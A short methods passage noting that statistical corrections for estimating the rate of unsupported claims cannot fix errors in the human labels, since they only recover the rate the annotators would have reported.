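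No correction can remove errors in the human labels. All these methods estimate the rate the annotators would have reported if they had labelled everything. If annotators miss a fifth of the unsupported claims, the corrected rate will exclude those claims too.
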